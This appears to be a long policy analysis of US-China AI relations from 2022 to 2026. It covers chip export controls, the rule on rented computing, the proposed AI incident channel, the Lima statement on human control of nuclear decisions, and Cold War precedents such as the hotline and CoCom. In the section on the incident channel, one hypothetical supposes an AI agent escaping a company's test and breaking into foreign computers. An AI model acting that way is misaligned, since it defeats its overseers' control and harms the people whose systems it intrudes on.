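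The H200 passes both tests, but Nvidia's newer B200, with a score of about 36,000, does not. Exporters also had to have an independent American laboratory test the chips, limit sales to China to half of the chip's sales in the United States, and sell only to buyers with safeguards against military use.

The controls started as a near-total ban on advanced AI chips but had become closer to a cap on chip quality combined with a quota. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them. Licensed sales also depend on Chinese demand and the Chinese government's consent.

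### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, dated 17 May, opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. But DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by specialists published at Stanford, called the promise of the new dialogue channels the governments had announced uncertain.

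The next AI talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry described them as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva meeting, but Bessent led the US side in September, and the agenda also included tariffs and investment.

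Bessent focused on the incident channel in these talks. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last evening, and China published its own list the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared the passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Both governments promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange in the autumn and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

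The American and Chinese accounts of the dialogue differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it an "AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. Trump prefers this term for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the dialogue to machines that surpass humans. Chinese officials kept writing "AI" in English, which suggests they did not take the agreement on terminology very seriously.

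China's list also includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Either arrangement might cover a military crisis involving AI, and it is unclear from the list how the two would work together.

Some American officials wanted to keep the talks narrow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The administration had agreed to exchange views and warnings with China, but not to limit what American companies could build.

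### What the incident channel lacks

Reporters compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The American and Soviet governments set up that link in 1963 with a memorandum that specified the equipment, the cable route and who would maintain each end. In a 1971 agreement, they specified when to use such links. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

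China's list describes the incident channel in one sentence, which doesn't define an incident, name an office at either end, set an opening date or require a reply. The corresponding American sentence gives no more detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other.

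Defining an AI incident is harder than defining a nuclear one. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test and breaks into computers in the other country. The company's government may not find out for several days, and may then prefer not to tell a rival about a failure at one of its leading laboratories. The other government would see an intrusion from its rival's territory and might take it for a deliberate attack. A warning would be very useful, but neither government has publicly promised to give one.

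The original American proposal's focus on national security threats would keep minor faults off the line. It might also exclude early warnings, because officials often cannot tell at first whether an incident is serious. The two governments may also disagree about what threatens national security. A looser definition would produce more messages, some of them trivial, but would give officials practice using the line before an emergency.

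### Bessent's speech

On 10 November 2026, a week before he left for China, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks reported by Reuters (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

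This was more specific than the September texts. But Bessent was describing what American officials expected, and the published Chinese list does not mention testing methods.

He also linked competition with cooperation, saying that as the technology advanced, the two countries would have to manage new kinds of risk and show how they could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He warned against illusions about their differences. On trade, he said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple".

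Bessent, like NATO's ministers in the Harmel Report, accepted that rivals can talk without settling their main disputes. The ministers also argued that military strength would make détente more productive, but in the reported parts of his speech, Bessent did not make a similar argument about chip controls and AI talks. He presented competition as a fact that diplomats had to work around.

### Two events on 19 November

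Six days after the speech, BIS filed a rule on rented computing. Until then, a Chinese company could train a model on restricted chips without importing them. For example, it could rent time in a data centre in Malaysia, send its data there and download the finished model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this route by controlling the chips that go into such data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is based there.

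Morrison Foerster explains that computing power counts as significant above a total processing score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that work as a single system count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for permitted work and later switches them to Chinese customers.

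BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it thought they posed a smaller threat to national security. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The law firm considers BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so some operators may challenge BIS.

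The rule contains three other changes:

- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a restricted AI chip.
- BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

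The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still revise the details.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the same Thursday. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The report does not mention the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

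The American side described a larger result. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but did not specify them. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition. Without a published joint text, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much of this Xi accepted as a commitment.

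### What had happened by early December

The controls on rented computing were in force by 5 December 2026, although many data centres still had more than two months to obtain a licence. The talks had produced less. Officials had held one exchange on AI in September, before the leaders formally agreed to the dialogue. They had promised another for November, but none had been publicly reported. They may have met privately, or they may regard the discussions in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue. There was no public sign that the incident channel was working.

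Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected the meeting to cover tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. A broad AI agreement there looked unlikely because, according to Stan, the United States had asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

### One strategy or two?

Biden's officials came fairly close to describing a two-track policy. Sullivan often argued that intense competition with China required intense diplomacy. He meant this about the relationship as a whole, and it fits the autumn of 2023, when Biden tightened the chip controls and then agreed to AI talks. But the administration had been building the controls for a year and a half before the Geneva meeting, and it did not make either policy depend on the other.

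The Treasury's role is the best evidence of a joint strategy under Trump. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the controls while he was negotiating the dialogue. He must have known that the rule and the summit would coincide, and he could have sought a delay if he had thought the rule would wreck the talks.

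The same sentence may also be a sign of conflict. An agency rarely announces that another department wrote its rule, and Bessent had publicly described differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. He played down the differences after Shenzhen, saying everyone was following Trump's instructions.

The administration also had a domestic reason to act that week, whether or not Trump was meeting Xi. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was long awaited and could help the department answer its critics. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia until that month. The New York Times had reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close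 to Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company secrets had been compromised. The administration still expected hard questions from Congress about how Chinese companies were obtaining American chips.

Earlier controls also came within weeks of a summit. BIS issued the 2022 rules five weeks before Biden met Xi in Bali, the 2023 rules four weeks before they met in California, and the December 2024 rules two weeks after they met in Lima. This timing is weak evidence that anyone planned the controls and the talks together, because the leaders usually meet at the APEC and G20 summits, which tend to fall late in the year.

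Chip controls and AI talks most likely developed separately until Bessent began to join them in 2026. No known American document argues that they need each other, and Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest the opposite. He said that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he defended the chip restrictions and urged American laboratories to stay ahead. He was trying to protect the agreement by keeping it separate from the rivalry.

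## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear decisions, and what followed?

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is one sentence long. Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Two years later, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi applied a similar idea to all major military operations.

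### One sentence in three accounts

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence does not mention AI, although the surrounding paragraph is about AI. Read literally, it applies to any machine, including a simple automatic trigger.

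China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) says the leaders "stressed" the same need, in otherwise identical words. But it omits two points in the American account: a commitment to address the risks of AI systems and a call for prudence in developing military AI. Both points appear in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which a spokesperson issued about three and a half hours later.

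The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear sentence came at the end of the main part of the first Chinese account. It thought China might have been reluctant, since earlier reports had described American officials pressing it for such an agreement. China may well have been reluctant, but the sentence's position is weak evidence of that. The three accounts agree on the nuclear sentence itself.

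### What the sentence leaves open

Suppose an AI system reads satellite data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a list of targets. The president has ten minutes to decide and approves the first option. Both governments could say they had kept to the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. But both the president's belief that an attack was under way and the choice of response came from the AI system.

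Human control has mattered most when people had grounds to doubt a machine. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into them, and officers found the mistake by checking other sensors. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. If all of an officer's sensors fed into one AI system, the officer might have less evidence to check its warnings against.

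Early warning matters more as China's nuclear posture changes. The Pentagon believes that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The United States has long kept the same option. Leaders who plan to fire within minutes depend heavily on their early-warning systems.

The United States had already adopted a broader rule for itself. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence includes neither "informing," which plausibly covers warning and targeting advice, nor "executing," which covers what happens after the order.

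The agreement also leaves out conventional weapons, even those that could start a nuclear war. An AI-guided drone that tracked and sank a missile submarine would use no nuclear weapon, but the country that lost the submarine might fear that it was about to lose the rest of its deterrent.

The leaders also did not say which human must be in control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch the surviving missiles. Few people would find this reassuring, but it arguably satisfies the sentence agreed in Lima because the officers decided whether to launch.

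Some later descriptions overstate the agreement's scope. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) write that the presidents agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. Those systems include sensors, communications and missiles, but the leaders mentioned only the decision to use the weapons.

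### A promise that outsiders can hardly check

The Lima statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. The leaders affirmed a "need" but promised no specific action, and each government reported the affirmation in its own summary of the conversation. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

Human control would be difficult to verify even with a treaty. Satellites can count missile silos, and the INF Treaty let inspectors visit bases, but an inspector checking for human control would need to know how warnings reach a leader, which software shapes them and what happens if the leader dies. An enemy planning a first strike would want the same information, so neither government is likely to share it.

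Even full access would let inspectors verify little. Programmers could change the software after an inspection, and no inspector can tell whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation has really thought about it. The two governments could still describe their procedures in general terms, which might at least show whether they mean the same thing by "human control."

### Where the idea came from

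Britain, France and the United States had all accepted the principle by 2022. That June, the British defence ministry promised in its AI strategy to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons at all times. The three governments then committed jointly to the principle in a paper for that summer's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

American officials tried to get other countries to adopt the principle. They included a nuclear clause in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that countries endorsed that November. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the Western commitment. China did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a document containing the principle at a conference in Seoul that September.

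From 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing also brought together American and Chinese former officials, officers and researchers to discuss military AI outside official channels. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described the meetings in a joint essay in 2020. People in such meetings can try out ideas without committing their governments. The meetings may have made the Lima sentence easier to negotiate, but there is no good public evidence that it originated in them.

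A year earlier, just before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they were about to pledge limits on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but they announced no such pledge. When asked in Lima whether China had changed its position, Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement in California and now there was one.

China's decision is more striking because it had suspended official arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which limits how many weapons a state has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes and miscalculations. China has long refused to negotiate limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and the sentence about human control did not require it to accept any.

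### American law and votes abroad

Five weeks after the Lima meeting, on 23 December 2024, Biden signed the annual defence act, in which Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The declaration is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have denied funds for launching nuclear weapons through an autonomous system without meaningful human control, did not pass in that Congress.

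The US military still wants AI in the systems that support nuclear decisions. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could help commanders understand a situation and choose among options faster, but must never make the decision for them.

In the autumn of 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States voted against it and China did not support it. The resolution dealt with whole command systems, so a government that wanted AI for early warning could oppose it and still keep its Lima promise. This may explain the two governments' positions, but the vote also suggests that neither was in a hurry to turn the promise into a wider international rule. Both also declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at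 a conference in Spain in February 2026.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent said in a television interview reported by AsiaOne that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's term for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

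If the agreement covers every military decision, a warship's automatic defences would violate it whenever they shot down a missile without the crew's approval. A rule covering only major operations would let a general approve an attack in which thousands of drones choose their own targets. This narrower rule is much closer to existing American policy. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot.

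"Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can be involved in a decision just by receiving a report of it or pressing a button when told to.

Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no agreement on military decisions, only Xi's call for AI to stay under human control. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports from the Chinese readout that he had said something very similar in Washington in September, so his remark in Shenzhen is poor evidence that he had accepted anything new.

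Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. BigGo Finance reported that he referred to "minimum guardrails" but did not define them. No official American text of a military agreement is publicly known. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent may have reported a real understanding that Chinese officials preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound firmer than it was. The Lima statement is so far much better documented, because both governments published nearly the same sentence within a day.

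Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a timetable or planning arms-control talks. They also declared that nuclear war must never be fought, a statement that Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) traced to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985. The dialogue could be used to define human control, and it would include Russia, which had no part in the Lima statement. But Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

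### The hotline and the accidents agreement

The American and Soviet governments also made agreements about nuclear danger while each suspected the other of wanting to dominate it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. Ten months later, on 30 August 1963, the two governments opened a direct line. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave leaders time to think and were easier to translate accurately.

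The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War in June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Soviet forces could have taken this as American entry into the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

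Johnson could send that message without trusting Kosygin, and Kosygin could check it against what the aircraft then did. The hotline was much less useful when the two countries' interests really clashed. When President Jimmy Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter did not believe.

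In the accidents agreement of 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents, and of unidentified objects detected by their warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each would also announce planned missile launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. If one side's nuclear weapon was involved in an accident, that side would try to make it harmless or destroy it.

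The first article of the 1971 agreement is the part closest to the Lima statement. Each side undertook to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, "as it deems necessary". Each government judged its own safeguards, and the other could not inspect them. Like that article, the 2024 Lima statement is a promise the other side cannot verify, but it lacks the 1971 agreement's other duties, which a rival could see being performed.

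| Arrangement | Form | What each side should do | Can the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Signed memorandum | Keep a direct line working | Yes, if the line fails or nobody answers |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Signed, binding agreement | Guard against accidental use and give specified warnings | Partly, if an expected warning never comes |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Matching sentences in separate accounts | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly ever |
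| Shenzhen agreement, 2026 | Known from Bessent's remarks | Involve a human in major military operations | Hardly ever |

China can give the United States warnings without trusting it. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and gave American officials some advance notice, although no treaty with the United States required it. A rule that each side must warn the other if an AI fault affects its nuclear warning system would build on that precedent. The incident channel might carry such warnings, but neither government has said that it will.

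### What the statement is worth against each kind of rival

Leaders of an expansionist state do not want a computer to start a nuclear war for them. Xi has particular reasons to want personal control, since he chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces and the Communist Party insists on absolute authority over them. He replaced the top two commanders of the missile force in 2023. A leader who distrusts his generals might not trust a machine either, though he might prefer one because it can't plot against him.

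The one way an expansionist state could gain from automation is by convincing an opponent that its missiles would fire automatically once a line was crossed, which might make the opponent back down. But the threat works only if the opponent knows about it, so the state's leaders would have to abandon the Lima statement publicly.

A state that fears attack has a better reason than an expansionist one to automate nuclear launches in secret. It worries that an enemy could kill its leaders and destroy most of its missiles before anyone could order retaliation. The Soviet leadership kept its Perimeter launch system secret because the system was meant more to guarantee retaliation than to intimidate. Chinese planners could have the same worry, since the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024, while the American stockpile held about 3,700. The promise to keep humans in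 control of nuclear decisions may therefore be at greater risk from a China that fears attack than from an expansionist one.

The statement does little to calm that fear, because a first strike ordered by an American president would be fully under human control. It reassures a security-seeking rival only that the United States does not intend to let a malfunctioning machine order an attack. It is a low-risk hedge because the United States gave up no weapons or options in exchange for it and would be little worse off if China broke its promise, provided that American planners had not relied on it.

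Sceptics can reply that the promise is worth very little because the United States had already followed the principle for years. Three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden's administration had again forbidden its agencies to remove humans from these decisions. Sullivan himself said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. A state loses nothing by promising what it already meant to do, so the statement does not help anyone tell one kind of rival from another.

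Nuclear declarations also have a poor record. In January 2022 the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Less than eight weeks later, Putin invaded Ukraine and put Russian nuclear forces on special alert.

Sullivan answered that "you need to start somewhere". He was less worried about an immediate handover to machines than about two nuclear powers with advanced AI agreeing on almost nothing about nuclear weapons or AI. On this view, the statement matters because it gave them a first point of agreement to build on.

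Writing down an intention that both sides already have is also useful because neither government could be sure of the other's plans in 2024, and faster weapons may make automation more tempting later. A general who then proposes automating nuclear decisions will have to explain why the country should go back on its leader's word. This obstacle is small, but creating it takes almost no effort.

The sceptics are right that the Lima statement changed little by itself, and Sullivan's defence depends on what the two governments did to build on it. Their official AI talks lapsed for most of the next two years. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly explained what human control requires, even for nuclear weapons.

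## Do chip controls do what military strength did for NATO?

US chip controls and NATO's forces are both broadly meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. But NATO threatened to fight only if the Soviet Union attacked, while the controls slow China's progress in AI whether or not China attacks anyone. The controls more closely resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western governments limited sales of technology to the Soviet bloc.

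### Threatening a rival and slowing it down

The punishment NATO threatened depended largely on what a Soviet leader did. One who did not want to invade Western Europe could avoid that punishment by not invading, though he might still fear NATO's forces and spend more on his own.

A Chinese leader cannot avoid chip controls in the same way. Chinese companies have had to do without the best American chips since October 2022, and the rules do not list steps that China could take to get them back. The controls are a form of denial, which means withholding what a rival needs to become stronger.

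Export controls can also punish an attack. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the restrictions the United States and its allies placed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He wanted to use such controls "to impose costs on adversaries". Three weeks later, the United States imposed its first AI chip controls on China, though not in response to an invasion.

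In principle, the United States could threaten to tighten the controls if China attacked Taiwan. That threat would carry more weight if Chinese companies depended on American chips, but each new restriction leaves the United States with less to withhold. The threat of sanctions failed to deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022.

Chip controls are less frightening than an army in that they cannot be used to invade a country, so they pass Jervis's test for a defensive weapon. A president can also reverse them quickly. But a state that wants security thinks about its position in ten years as well as today, and the controls are meant to make that future position weaker than it would otherwise be.

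### A balance and a lead

Two rivals can share the "balance of forces" that NATO's ministers promised in 1967, but only one of them can have a lead. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain technologies. That approach let competitors advance as long as they stayed behind. For advanced chips, he said, the United States now had to keep as large a lead as possible.

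Other officials described a narrower aim. Kot (2025) collects several of their statements in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. The Commerce Department said China's military had used supercomputers to help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Commerce Secretary Raimondo said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the controls were not designed to stifle China's modernization. But the analyst Jon Bateman thought the controls would "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

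Trump's policy looks partly like the old sliding scale, because it allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 but not the newer B200. But Trump and Bessent still talk about keeping a lead, and no official is known to have said how large a lead would be enough.

If China mainly wanted security, it might accept a balance, because it could still defend itself. An open-ended American lead might eventually leave it unable to. American leaders might have no plan to exploit the lead, but Chinese leaders could not be sure of that, and future American leaders might decide to exploit it.

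Some Americans are equally afraid of parity. CNAS argues that even near-equal capabilities would be dangerous, because an uncooperative China would probably drag both countries into a race to the bottom on safety and ethical standards. If Chinese analysts think the same about the United States, neither country can feel safe unless it is ahead. This is close to Jervis's "deep" security dilemma.

However, NATO's balance depended on a technological lead. *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 expert-panel report from the National Academies, explains that after the Second World War the Western allies stopped trying to outproduce the Soviet Union and relied on better military technology to offset its larger forces. The allies therefore needed better weapons just to stay roughly level.

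An American official could make a similar argument about China, which has the world's largest navy by number of ships and would fight close to its own coast in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese official could reply that the United States has far more nuclear warheads and needs no further advantage. Both comparisons are accurate, but each official would be choosing the one that made their own country look weaker.

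### One chip, two uses

The United States could reassure China more easily if it could restrict military chips and leave civilian ones alone. But scientists can look for new drugs on the same machines that officers use to plan air strikes, and a satellite photograph of the data centre wouldn't show the difference. Military and civilian uses are even harder to separate for trained models, because an army can copy the weights.

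Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear facilities are visible and serve a fairly narrow purpose, so inspectors can watch them. But to check that a country was not using AI for weapons, inspectors would need access to both its military and its economic secrets.

Kot adds a political reason. From the 1990s the United States usually approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. This policy depended on knowing which Chinese buyers were civilian. As Xi Jinping tied private companies and the armed forces more closely to the state's goals, American officials became less confident that they could tell which buyers were civilian. They eventually restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole country.

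Kot warns that the argument rests on a single case. An obvious alternative explanation is that American officials wanted a lead in the whole technology and therefore restricted China as a whole. Both explanations predict much the same rules. The exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 rule on rented computing slightly supports Kot's account, because an agency that wanted to hold back China's entire AI industry would have had less reason to grant the exemption.

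For a peaceful China, the result is much the same under either explanation. Its hospitals and universities lose access to chips because its army might use them, and it has no good way to prove that the army won't.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members would make military AI recognizable, for example with separate hardware or watermarks that others could verify. The United States might then be able to aim its controls more narrowly. They think companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. A government that wanted to hide a military system would still be tempted to leave off the watermark.

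### How CoCom changed with détente

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in January 1950. It had no treaty behind it, and its decisions required every member's agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, an Office of Technology Assessment (1979) study for the US Congress. The committee kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the other members for an exception.

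In 1967, fourteen of the fifteen NATO allies belonged to CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western controls on strategic exports to communist countries, but the Harmel Report does not mention it. The allies restricted these exports alongside military deterrence without presenting the two as one policy.

CoCom's members tightened their controls during the Korean War. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, then fell to 118 by July 1958. China faced even stricter rules until 1957 under a separate committee, ChinCom. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes ChinCom as a punishment for China's role in Korea and reports that Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on it. If this is right, some Chinese officials may see today's controls as a punishment too, whatever American officials intend.

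During the détente of the 1970s, the list hardly changed, but members approved far more exceptions to it.

| Year | Items on the embargo list | Value of approved exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 156 | $19 million |
| 1972 | 151 | $124 million |
| 1976 | 149 | $162 million |

Inflation explains only a small part of this rise. Computers accounted for 23 per cent of the approved value in 1971 and 63 per cent in 1977. That year the members turned down only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American companies also benefited, since the United States obtained nearly half of the exceptions in most years.

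In 1969 Congress passed a more liberal export law, but President Nixon blocked several attempts by the Commerce Department to shorten the American list of controlled exports because he wanted better Soviet behaviour first. The United States and its allies later approved sales of whole car and semiconductor factories. Even so, French officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom was "against the spirit of detente".

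*Cold War Computer Arms Race*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, argues that economic and academic cooperation under détente gave the Soviet Union access to technology with military uses, especially computers.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other CoCom members to stop approving exceptions for the Soviets. In January 1982, CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*. Over the next few years, its members added chipmaking equipment, robotics and software to the control list but removed less powerful computers.

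CoCom's exceptions therefore gave Soviet leaders something they could lose through bad conduct, which made denial work a little more like deterrence. But the incentive was weak in 1968, the year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The value of exceptions slipped from $11 million to $8 million that year, then more than doubled the next.

CoCom also resembled chip controls in seeking a technological lead. The historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, in a book reviewed in Bunk's *Cold Controls*, write that American controls during the high Cold War aimed to secure "strategic lead-times" over the Soviet Union. So the United States sought a balance in military forces and a lead in technology at the same time. In the present US rivalry with China, American forces in the Pacific play much of the role that NATO's armies did, and chip controls play the role of CoCom.

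### The case that denial protects deterrence

Defenders of the controls can argue that deterrence fails if the rival becomes strong enough to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China values a piece of territory at 10 and expects to lose 5 by attacking it, after allowing for the chance that the United States will fight. If China has a 90 per cent chance of taking the territory, its expected gain is 9, more than the expected loss. If the controls weaken its military AI and cut that chance to 40 per cent, the expected gain falls to 4 and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The United States would then have prevented the attack through denial, without making any new threat.

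A case from the 1980s shows how civilian goods can affect military power. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled machine tools in breach of CoCom's rules. The Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility. Galeev and Sastry write that the tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter and so harder for American forces to track. Soviet designers had already been quieting their submarines, so the sale was probably not the only cause. But it plausibly weakened NATO's defences more than many openly military purchases would have.

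Denial can also give a rival a reason to attack early. In the same example, suppose China has a 90 per cent chance of success now but expects it to fall to 40 per cent in five years. Attacking now has an expected net gain of 4, and attacking in five years an expected net loss of 1. An expansionist China would do better to strike before the controls had their full effect. A security-seeking China might also consider striking early if it thought it would soon be unable to defend itself.

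American trade with Japan before Pearl Harbor supports both arguments, because the sales strengthened a dangerous rival and stopping them brought war closer. When Congress renewed export controls in 1949, members recalled that American companies had sold Japan goods that it later used against Americans. But after the United States cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders decided to go to war before their reserves ran out.

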